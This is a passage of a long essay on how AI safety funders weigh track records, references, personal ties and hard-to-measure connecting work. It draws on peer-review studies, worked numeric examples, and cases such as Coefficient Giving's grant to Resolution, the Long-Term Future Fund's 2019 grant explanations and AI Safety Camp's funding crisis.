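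Most applicants also leave out their failures, so someone who succeeded three times in four attempts can look the same on paper as someone who needed twenty. The grantmaker can ask applicants for everything they have worked on in the past few years, including what they abandoned and why. A good reason for stopping may even count in their favour. Daniel persuaded two researchers to drop projects that were making no progress, but if funders reward only finished work, the next researchers he advises will have a reason to ignore his advice.

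### How well past output predicts later output

Even a complete and accurate record is a noisy signal, because past success depends partly on luck. A grantmaker should therefore expect an applicant's later output to be closer to average than their past output. How much closer depends on the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they have no straight-line relationship and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Suppose output follows a bell curve, the correlation is 0.5, and Ruth's past output was two standard deviations above average. Her expected later output is then one standard deviation above average, and she has about a one in eight chance of doing worse than the average applicant. The true correlation for AI safety researchers could be higher or lower.

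Medical research offers some evidence, though it concerns expert panels' judgement rather than records alone. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists had scored the applications, considering both the proposal and the applicant. The study tested whether grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents.

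To check whether the panels had done well simply by favouring famous applicants, Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and type of degree. A score one standard deviation worse still went with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work. The panels seem to have noticed something beyond these details of an applicant's career. It may have been the quality of the proposal, the applicant's standing among colleagues, or both. Standing could attract citations whether or not the research was better. Li and Agha could follow only funded grants, so they couldn't find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

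Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) disputed how useful NIH's peer review scores were in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, because NIH by then often funded only about one application in ten. Within that group, the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones.

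Both findings can be true, because two groups can have different averages even when most of their results overlap. Suppose the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve, with one grant in six getting more than three times as many citations as the median grant and one in six getting less than a third as many. Suppose also that a score one standard deviation worse lowers citations by 15 per cent. If a funder compares two grants whose scores are one standard deviation apart, the one with the better score will get more citations only about 54 per cent of the time.

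Fang and colleagues' result also depends on which grants they studied. Any score predicts less well among people who all have good scores, so the panels may still have been useful for rejecting weak applications. Similarly, a track record may help AI safety funders identify the weakest applicants but help little in choosing between Ruth and another researcher with five papers.

Track records are probably a worse guide in AI safety than in medicine. Well-known scientists may find it easier to publish and attract citations, so a record partly predicts further fame. This makes records look more useful than they are when success is measured by publications and citations, whereas an AI safety funder wants to prevent a catastrophe. Many of its applicants are also early in their careers and have little past output to judge.

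### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, an organisation with almost no track record, though its founders had strong ones. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the grant's announcement to July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Under its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy had aimed to decide within about two months and expected most grants to be no larger than $5 million.

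Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). At OpenAI and DeepMind he helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI safety.

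Resolution also cites the £30 million Alignment Project, a funding programme that some of Resolution's founders ran at the institute. An outsider can check most of that claim. UK AISI put total support at £27 million when it announced the first 60 awards, and later contributions or rounding might explain the difference. Neither figure shows whether the 60 projects produced good research.

The founders' record is good evidence that they can do this kind of research and lead others in it. Their reputation may also help the organisation recruit, whether or not it predicts results. Resolution gives it as a reason to expect leading theorists to join. Coefficient Giving made a similar bet on Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Twelve days after their first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will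 encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The medal is weak evidence that he can run an institute, but other mathematicians will probably listen to him.

A record is much weaker evidence that a research problem can be solved. Resolution acknowledges that all its bets could fail, that it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that automated research may not work in time. Suppose an approach has a 10 per cent chance of working if a team carries it out well. An ordinary team might carry it out well half the time, and a team with a superb record 90 per cent of the time. The better team raises the overall chance of success from 5 per cent to 9 per cent, which is a large improvement, but no team could raise it above 10 per cent. The founders may be better than most at choosing promising approaches, and some left secure posts to pursue them, but researchers can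 easily be too optimistic about their own ideas.

Irving's best-known achievement has the same limitation. Resolution describes the training method he helped to establish as today's main alignment technique, but it also considers most of the AI companies' methods reactive and lacking any explanation of when they will fail. His record shows that he can help to develop a method that companies adopt, but not that he can find one that would work for far more capable systems. Resolution also hopes to grow to between 40 and 80 people within two years, which would require managers and security staff whose skills have little to do with the founders' research.

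The conditions on the last $52 million, about a third of the total, may protect Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough good people. But they measure growth, and an organisation could hire well and use a lot of computing power without making progress in its research.

Under the governance call, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to give new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a larger grant once it had seen some results. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, had received four years of support when Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over the next three. Coefficient could judge Epoch partly by what it had done with earlier grants, but had no such evidence about Resolution.

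Starting small would also have had drawbacks. Resolution believes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years, so a two-year trial might have used up much of the time available. Experienced researchers might also have been unwilling to leave secure jobs for an organisation with a small budget. These are good arguments for moving quickly, but they depend on when superintelligence arrives and whether the research needs a large organisation, and the founders' past work doesn't settle either question.

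The grant could also make it harder for other people to build a record. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities. It may also recruit experienced researchers who would otherwise have founded their own organisations. The base grant includes a small budget for regranting to researchers elsewhere, which may offset some of the harm.

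## Using references and personal ties

Even a complete track record leaves out most of how a person works. Ruth's publications cover four results, but they don't show whether she met her deadlines, how she reacted when a co-author found a mistake, or whether she would tell a funder that a project was failing while there was still money to return. Someone who shared an office with her for two years may well know, because he has watched her make hundreds of small decisions.

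### What acquaintances know

Personal knowledge is most useful for judging important qualities that leave little trace. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), a fund manager described a grantee as "unusually truth-seeking" and unlikely to give a one-sided account of topics he felt strongly about. The manager formed this opinion by meeting him and could hardly have got it from a CV. A year earlier another manager, Oliver Habryka, credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, with integrity because its core staff had worked on the problem when doing so brought little money or status. He also gathered from past participants' reviews of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers do research in teams, that personal conflicts had affected many participants badly, which a list of the teams' publications would not have shown.

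Funders get such knowledge by asking for references, phoning other funders, and meeting applicants at conferences. Some also share offices or even houses with applicants. Daniel can choose his referees and prepare for a meeting, but he has much less control over what a grantmaker notices over a year of working down the corridor from him, so that evidence is the hardest to fake. However, she can get such evidence only about people who are already near her.

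### LTFF's explanations of 2019

Most funders keep this kind of reasoning private. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) is an unusually full public example. In it, four managers explained 21 grants worth $875,150 and two recommendations that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, did not approve. The managers voted independently and then discussed the applications. The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the explanation, so readers mostly got that manager's view.

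Many of the explanations relied on trust. Matt Wage wrote that "multiple people we trust" had recommended one researcher, and that an academic the managers trusted had a good impression of another. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to any of them. One had been chief technology officer of a company Zhu co-founded. Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three researchers' work. This was a sensible check, but a MIRI researcher had also recommended one of the three grants, so the assessment of that grantee's work might not be independent of the recommendation.

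Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as him. He declared this as a conflict of interest and also advised caution because the grant depended mainly on his own recommendation and he had seen no "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" that clearly showed Flexman's judgement and competence. The evidence in Flexman's favour was Habryka's own impression, the opinions of other people he talked to, and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who had asked for money to hire Flexman. Salvatier's praise is more credible because he was willing to rely on Flexman for his own project, but he also stood to gain from the grant.

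The largest grant of the round, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Habryka worked for LessWrong in the same building, and was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong. He admitted being slightly hesitant to criticise individuals there harshly, though he thought the effect was small. He still criticised CFAR at length. For example, he had gathered from recent conversations that most of its staff had little interest in improving the introductory workshops, which he considered among its most valuable work. An outsider would have had no reason to hold back, but would have struggled to learn what the staff thought.

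Contact with other researchers sometimes led Habryka to fund work he would otherwise have turned down. He doubted that Alex Turner's research on limiting an AI system's side effects would solve the central problems, but he recommended $30,000 because he admired how Turner worked and because researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the results. He thought that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less.

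He also openly acknowledged insiders' advantage. When he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, he argued that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has already shown skill and earned trust than to find someone completely new. An equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show they were trustworthy. This may be true of each grant, but a funder that always reasons this way will rarely support outsiders during the years they need to become known.

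Applicants didn't have to know the grantmaker. Habryka recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give books to mathematics olympiad medallists, although he did not know Yagudin and had received no major endorsement of his team. He called this the weakest part of the case, but the team was working with two groups that had run similar projects successfully, and little could go wrong.

Some readers attacked the grants. Another reader found the explanations more informative than those of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its openness, and warned that making Habryka defend every grant against rude comments would discourage funders from writing more. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s *August 2019* (2019) still explained its 13 grants in much the same way, but the fund published only short explanations that November. Habryka's explanations were also less detailed by April 2020, which he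 blamed on the pandemic and his decision to spend less time on the fund. When LTFF reported on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, it left out 52 grantees who had asked for privacy and had received $1.41 million in total.

### How the grantees did

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked for the results of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He searched the web and two forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the grant had seemed likely to achieve.

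| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, or 11 of the 17 that Sempere found enough information about. He put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money (41 per cent) than to their share of all the grants (48 per cent). The rate disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

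Sempere's method favoured legible work, and he was at first inclined to treat a lack of public information as a sign of failure. But when he followed up some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, illegible or hard to find. The clearest success he described publicly was Robert Miles, whose videos had gone from about 20,000 views each to 107,000.

Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because he thought he had conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round. Reviewers with no ties to the people under review are hard to find in such a small field.

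People with experience of the kind of work they proposed did much better than the others, which supports the use of track records. Sempere didn't report whether people the managers knew did better than strangers, and he didn't follow the applicants whom LTFF rejected. So his results can't show whether the managers' personal knowledge improved their choices.

### Referees who know one another

Several references can make up for the weakness of each one, but only if the referees make different mistakes. With a single signal from Daniel's friends, the funder's estimate of him was 54.6. Suppose the funder speaks to three referees, and each gives a reading of 65 with an error whose standard deviation is 15. If the errors are independent, averaging the readings reduces the error variance from 225 to 75. The signal's weight rises from 0.31 to 0.57, and the estimate rises to 58.6. This is just above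 the bar of 58, so Daniel gets his grant, though the chance that his true quality is below the bar is still nearly even.

Referees who know one another tend to share errors. All three may have heard the same flattering story about a project Daniel rescued, perhaps from Daniel. For a number of referees *n*, the rule is:

variance of average error = variance of one error × (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) ÷ *n*

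If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 150. The weight is then 0.4, the estimate is 56, and the funder turns Daniel down. Even a correlation of 0.1 would put him just below the bar, at 57.9. With a correlation of 0.5, calling a hundred of his friends would raise the estimate only to 57, about as much as two independent referees would.

The calculation also assumes that the referees are a fair sample of the people who know Daniel. Suppose an applicant of average quality, 50, knows ten possible referees with independent errors of 15. If he can guess which three think most highly of him, their readings will average about 66. He would look slightly better than Daniel just because he chose his referees well. Research on academic funding also gives some reason to worry about who chooses the referees. *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications* reports that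 scores at the Swiss National Science Foundation differed depending on who had nominated the reviewer, and that adjusting for other differences barely changed this.

### One refusal, counted several times

Other funders can act as referees too, and relying on them saves time. In April 2019 LTFF gave $27,000 to Jacob L.'s forecasting project. Habryka had not assessed it in detail because the Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had already done so. That was a reasonable way to handle a small grant, but a fourth funder that saw three supporters would be wrong to assume that all three had looked closely.

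Refusals can mislead in the same way. People who try to help new AI safety groups complain that funders keep asking, "Why has nobody else funded you?" The question is fair if the other funders decided independently. Suppose a funder turns down half of all good projects and 90 per cent of bad ones, and a new project is equally likely to be good or bad. After one refusal, the chance that it is good is 36 per cent. After four independent refusals, the chance is 9 per cent. But suppose the first funder assessed the project and the next three refused because the first one had. The chance is still 36 per cent, because only one funder has assessed the project, but a fifth funder that treats the four refusals as independent will put it at 9 per cent.

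Negative opinions may also spread more easily than positive ones. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and then saw scores that supposedly came from other evaluators. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators worked in similar fields made no measurable difference.

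A refusal may also reflect a funder's lack of money rather than the quality of the application. LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because there was less money for work on the long-term future. At the new bar, it would have refused 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. In 2023 it put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that passed this higher bar, because it was unsure how much money it would have. An applicant who had to tell the next funder that LTFF had not funded them might well have been better than someone LTFF had funded a year earlier.

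Funders don't always follow one another. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $50,000 to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, although another effective altruism fund had declined to support it. LTFF thought the project fitted the other fund slightly better but still considered it a strong proposal. Sempere later judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

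Funders can also share the reasons for their decisions. Before LTFF supported AI Safety Camp, Habryka talked to Nicole Ross, who had considered funding it from a different programme. She worried, among other things, that talented people might have a bad experience there and leave the field. LTFF published her concerns alongside its own. A later funder could then check whether the organisers had dealt with these concerns, which it couldn't have done if it had known only the decision.

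### Favouritism and expertise in science funding

The evidence on personal ties is better in science than in AI safety. For the best-known study, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Wennerås and Wold went to court to get the scores that reviewers at the Swedish Medical Research Council had given to 114 applicants for 20 fellowships. Reviewers had rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4, and Wennerås and Wold compared these ratings with the applicants' publications and citations.

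Applicants with ties to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants of the same sex without such ties. To make up the difference, an applicant without ties would have needed roughly three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Men had about the same advantage over women. The council did not allow reviewers to score applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from other committee members. A letter of recommendation added 0.10 points in one of the researchers' three main models and made no significant difference in the other two.

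Wennerås and Wold's percentages imply that only about 14 applicants had ties, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also did not follow the applicants' later careers. The other committee members may have heard something true about the applicants that their publications didn't show. But a later replication with new applications to the council found that ties to a reviewer still raised scores by about 15 per cent. By then, women scored about 10 per cent higher than comparable men.

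Ties may even affect how people judge finished work. Researchers examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that tells reviewers to consider only whether a paper is scientifically valid. They mapped who had written papers with whom. For each step closer a reviewer was to the author on this map, the reviewer's score tended to be about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. So Ruth may also benefit from her connections if a friend reads her papers for the funder.

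To tell whether close reviewers are biased or just better informed, one needs to know how good the proposals were. Danielle Li studied this problem at NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). In a 2013 draft of the paper, she described using almost 100,000 applications and counting a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants with more and fewer close reviewers would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

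Li also had to measure the quality of proposals that NIH had rejected. Applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research by the time they applied, and they published it even without the grant. She matched the titles of applications to the applicants' later papers and counted the citations. In the draft, each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But scores also predicted results better when close reviewers were present.

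In the published study, Li concluded that the benefits of expertise slightly outweigh the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. Li still considered bias a serious problem, because students from minorities or rural universities might never enter a field that looked like an "old boys club". Her estimate doesn't include this effect, because people who never apply have no applications to measure.

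Citing someone's work is also very different from sharing a house with them, so Li's results support asking specialists in an applicant's field, whether or not they like the applicant, much more strongly than they support asking the applicant's friends. Some evidence even suggests that specialists are stricter than other reviewers when they don't know who the applicant is. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, cite a blinded experiment in which reviewers gave harsher scores to proposals closer to their own field.

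In AI safety, the information a close acquaintance of the applicant provides may or may not outweigh her bias. She may add more information than she would at NIH, because applicants have shorter records. But her bias may also do more damage, because two people can settle a typical Coefficient grant, while an NIH committee has dozens of members.

Suppose a grantmaker has worked with Daniel for years, and her reading of him is 65 with an error of only 8. Taken at face value, that gives an estimate of 59.1, enough for a grant. If her liking for him added 5 points, her reading should be 60 and the estimate 56.1, which is too low for a grant. A colleague who knew about the friendship, and roughly how much it distorts her judgement, could correct for it and still use what she knows. In practice nobody knows how large the correction should be, but a colleague who hasn't heard about the friendship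 won't make one at all.

### Applicants who rarely meet funders

Personal ties also affect who gets the chance to answer a funder's doubts. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps people around the world become AI safety researchers, appealed publicly for money in 2025 because it was running out. In explaining the shortfall, it said it should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have met funders face to face. Funders usually told Apart about their doubts only after deciding, and Apart thought it often had good answers but no chance to give them. It said grantmakers had been quite excited whenever its staff managed to talk with them at greater length.

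Apart had legible achievements, with between 9 and 15 of its researchers presenting work at each of the three latest major AI conferences. Yet it was surprised by how much personal stories mattered, and regretted leaving them out of its applications. It also said that LTFF had rated its application second highest among those its grantmaker was handling, but had turned it down because the fund was short of money and the grant was too large. If so, another funder would have been badly wrong to take this refusal as a judgement on Apart's work.

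But Apart gave this account while appealing for donations, and the funders may remember the decisions differently. Grantmakers may also sound more enthusiastic in conversation than they are. Many of the field's funders had previously given Apart grants, so they clearly knew about it. Apart also admitted mistakes unrelated to access, such as planning its growth on the assumption that its funding would keep rising. Its account shows how distance from funders could cost an organisation money, but not that distance was the main reason in this case.

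### Getting more out of references

A grantmaker with time for only three calls should choose people from separate circles. For Daniel, these might be someone he advised, someone who worked with him on something else, and someone who has disagreed with him in public. She should find at least one of them herself, since he will naturally suggest people who like him. She should also ask each referee how they know what they tell her. If two of them heard about the same success from the same friend, they count as one source for it. The calls and preparation might take three hours. At the earlier estimate of the value of her time, that comes to $3,300, or about 7 per cent of a $50,000 grant.

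Asking a referee whether they would recommend Daniel is unlikely to tell her much. Referees don't want to harm a friend, and they may fear that criticism will get back to him. Suppose 95 per cent of referees for good applicants say yes, as do 80 per cent of referees for weak ones. If Daniel had a 50 per cent chance of being good beforehand, a yes would raise it only to 54 per cent. She will rarely hear a no, which would lower it to 20 per cent.

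Specific questions are harder to answer with automatic praise. The grantmaker could ask what Daniel promised to do and when he did it, which of his opinions turned out to be wrong, and whether the referee would pay him for a year out of her own organisation's budget. A referee who can't think of a single example may not know him well enough to be useful. Before the grantmaker calls another funder, she should write down her own view of Daniel, so that a negative opinion is less likely to lower hers. Then she can ask whether the other funder assessed his work itself, what its doubts were, and whether it had just run out of money.

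Staff should declare their ties to applicants in writing before anyone discusses the grant, and describe them precisely. Colleagues learn more from "We shared a house for two years" than from "I know him socially". In Sweden, applicants with ties to reviewers still had an advantage when those reviewers were barred from scoring them, perhaps because the other reviewers knew about the ties. Li's results suggest that ignoring everything a close colleague knows would waste good information. A reasonable compromise is for her to write down what she has seen Daniel do, while somebody with no ties to him calls other referees and makes the decision. A very small fund may need to borrow that person from another funder.

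Finally, the grantmaker can send the applicant her main doubts before she decides. This would have addressed one of Apart's complaints. It takes one email, and it gives applicants in other countries the same chance to respond that others get by talking to her at conferences.

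## Judging work that consists of helping and connecting others

Good references would tell a grantmaker whether Daniel keeps his promises and gives sound advice, but she would still have to judge how valuable the advice was. People like him also comment on drafts, mentor newcomers, settle quarrels between colleagues, and know which of their many acquaintances should meet.

The results of this work appear in other people's records. If Daniel's comments save a paper, its author puts the paper on her CV. The organisation that grew out of his introduction reports its achievements to its own funders. Some of his best work leaves nothing to report, because researchers he talks out of a bad idea rarely announce that they gave it up, and colleagues he helps to settle a dispute just carry on working.

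Daniel may not know the results himself. People seldom write to say that an introduction led to something, and the effects can take years. One effective altruist was startled to learn that somebody had taken a job because of them more than a year earlier. But helpers can also overestimate their impact. A careers coach for programmers worried about getting too much credit, because nearly everyone called the conversations very helpful and the coach suspected they were just being polite. A grantmaker therefore can't assume that Daniel's own estimate is too low.

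Some organisers say that funders didn't value what they brought. Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, also worked with JJ Hepburn on AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. By her account, LTFF agreed in 2021 to pay Hepburn's salary but not hers, because the committee didn't like her personally. She left the field for a year. LTFF's managers may have valued her skill at bringing people together and had other objections, so her story doesn't show that they ignored it. Linsefors credits the camp's survival to her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen, who stayed as others came and went, and thinks that without someone like him it would have had an even chance of closing each year. Staying is valuable, but most people wouldn't think to list it as an achievement.

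People whose work is connecting others may need a personal connection to get funding for it. Linsefors says that moving from Sweden to a shared house in London let her meet the person whose guidance got her a grant.

### Evidence that helpers matter

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, uses unexpected deaths to measure what leading scientists do for the people around them. Such deaths usually have nothing to do with how their colleagues' own research was going. The economists compared co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early with co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. After a star's death, the co-authors' publication output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and stayed lower. The decline was concentrated among co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's,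 which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

If a scientist has 40 collaborators and each would produce 6 per cent less without her, her help adds as much output as 2.4 of them, on top of her own work. But the scientists in this study were famous for their own research, so a funder can't use the effects of their deaths to estimate how much somebody with no publications contributes.

Alexander Oettl separated helpfulness from productivity in *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012). He measured immunologists' helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in paper acknowledgements, then followed the co-authors of 149 who died. After a very helpful scientist died, the co-authors published about as many papers as before, but of lower quality. When the scientist had been productive but not helpful, Oettl found no effect on the co-authors. Criticism and advice seemed to matter more than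 lending materials or doing technical work.

This strongly supports Daniel's kind of work, and a funder that counted only papers would have missed the loss. But Oettl's helpers were working scientists, and he measured their effect on their coauthors, whereas Daniel comments on drafts by people he has never worked with. Acknowledgements also seldom mention introductions, and authors may thank a senior colleague out of politeness. AI safety papers and forum posts often thank people who read a draft, so a grantmaker could search for Daniel's name and then ask a few authors what they had changed because of him.

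The sociologist Ronald Burt has studied people who link groups that otherwise have little contact. For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he surveyed 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He mapped whom they discussed their work with, asked them for ideas to improve it, and had senior managers rate the ideas. Managers whose contacts came from separate groups were more likely to have ideas the raters thought valuable. They also tended to get higher pay, better evaluations and more promotions.

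Burt mostly measured what these links did for the managers who had them. Daniel gives that advantage away when he makes an introduction, because the two sides no longer need him to pass ideas along. Ability may also explain part of the pattern, since a company might give its best managers the jobs that involve many departments. Burt's findings are therefore a better reason to listen to Daniel's ideas than to pay for his introductions. Someone who knows both chip engineers and arms-control lawyers may notice a project that neither group would think of.

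### Keeping a record of help

A grantmaker can't learn from these studies whether Daniel himself is good at helping. He can make that easier to judge by logging each introduction he makes, with the date, the two people's names, why he thought they should meet and what he expected to happen. Each entry takes a few minutes, and he has to write it before he knows whether the introduction will succeed. One effective altruist who keeps such a list thought it would be worth the effort even if only one introduction in five turned out to be very useful.

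Suppose Daniel has logged 40 introductions. The grantmaker can pick ten of them at random, rather than let him choose, and contact both people in each pair separately. If two of the ten introductions were useful, she can guess that about a fifth of all 40 were, though the true share could easily be from under a tenth to nearly half.

Random sampling has a more serious weakness if most of the good came from one introduction. A random sample of 10 of the 40 entries has only a one in four chance of including the pair who founded an organisation. She should therefore also ask Daniel for his two best examples and investigate them closely, remembering that he chose them.

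As with references, she should ask specific questions. Did the two people meet? What did they do differently afterwards? Would they have met anyway, and if so, how much later? For comments on a draft, the author may still have the version from before Daniel read it. Disputes are harder to check because the people involved may want to keep them private, but each could say whether they would ask Daniel to help with another.

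Better records could change the decision. If the log and the calls gave the same signal as the praise from Daniel's friends, but with an error of 9 points instead of 15, the funder's estimate of him would rise from 54.6 to 58.3, just above the bar. They might also show that his friends had overrated him.

Programmes that help many people usually survey them later. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its alumni. According to an analysis of the replies, they came disproportionately from engaged and successful people, and alumni can only give their own opinion of how much difference the programme made.

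In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a little over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future, and asked what had led them to it and helped them along the way. It ran another such survey in 2023. Asking the people who were helped can reveal support that nobody had claimed credit for. However, people whom a programme put off the field won't be in the sample, and respondents may remember a well-known course more easily than a friend's remark. A funder that gives more money to whatever its respondents name will also favour whatever influenced the people it already knows about.

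### Dividing the credit for one career

Several organisations and people can honestly claim credit for the same person's career. Suppose Maya takes a course, Daniel introduces her to a mentor, and she becomes an AI safety researcher. Her chance of entering the field depended on which kinds of help she got.

| Help Maya gets | Chance that she enters the field |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Daniel's introduction only | 30% |
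| The course only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

Together, Daniel and the course raised her chance by 80 percentage points, from 10 to 90 per cent. It would have been 50 per cent without Daniel, so he can claim 40 points, and 30 per cent without the course, so the organisers can claim 60. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 100 points, so a funder that adds them will overstate its success by a quarter.

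The Shapley value avoids this. It gives each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival. If Daniel comes first, he raises Maya's chance from 10 to 30 per cent, or 20 points. If he comes second, he raises it from 50 to 90 per cent, or 40 points, so his share is 30 points. The course adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 50. The two shares add up to 80 points, the full rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

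A funder should use the divided figures to report what all its grants achieved. But if the course will continue either way and the funder is only deciding whether to renew Daniel's salary, it should use 40 points, because that is what it would lose without him. If it might end both grants, it should consider the full 80. Judging each grant separately can also understate their combined effect. If either the course or Daniel alone had been enough to raise Maya's chance to 90 per cent, each would look unnecessary as long as the other existed, and a funder that cut both for that reason would lose all 80 points.

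The percentages usually come from Maya's guess about how her life would have gone otherwise. She may also have had a good teacher and an employer who took a risk on her. Leaving them out makes Daniel's share look larger than it is.

### AI Safety Camp's funding crisis

AI Safety Camp has trained newcomers since 2018. Some of its grant money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. According to AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case*, the organisers then froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. They had $99,000 from SFF for participants' stipends, but nothing for their own salaries.

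Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth camp as volunteers, with 130 participants on 26 projects. In January 2024 they announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that their savings were running out and they couldn't do it again. The argument that followed was partly about how to judge a programme that mainly helps other people's careers.

Alumni of AI Safety Camp described its effect on their own careers. One, who worked at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had given the camp €5,000 and thought there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher without it. They also thought that four of the six people on their team had attended. In a later appeal by the camp, Ariel Gil guessed that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, and Hepburn put the delay at 18 months or more. These first-hand reports are valuable, but alumni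 who got nothing from the camp had little reason to join the discussion, and Hepburn had gone on to help run the camp.

The reported benefits also differ in size. Someone who starts a year earlier adds about one year of work, whereas someone who would otherwise never have started may add a whole career. A funder that counts both as "one new researcher" could overvalue the first many times over.

The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to investigate more systematically. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) used a survey with 24 replies and looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

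Of the 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the other participants, the rate across all 249 would be 1.6 per cent.

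| Method | Share of participants who became researchers because of the camp |
|---|---|
| All who first published after the camp | 20.8% |
| The same, without those who had related research experience | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% |
| The same people as a share of all participants | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. At that rate, a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 participants a year works out at $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher, and they used $12,000 to $30,000 as their middle range. At the survey's lowest rate, the same budgets would give $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, they estimated that LTFF paid about $53,000 for a year of one person's training and about $80,000 for a year of a researcher's work.

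So the camp looks cheap on most of these assumptions. But Holton and Yagudin didn't measure the quality of anyone's research, and they assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp did no harm. A new researcher also needs a salary, so if the field is short of money rather than people, another trained applicant may just end up waiting for funding.

They also found some evidence that the camp was valuable as a network. The median respondent had been in touch with five other participants after the camp, and two respondents had begun new AI safety collaborations with people they met there, separate from their camp projects. The count of new researchers leaves out these connections and any help the camp gave to people who were already researchers.

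### What the sceptics saw

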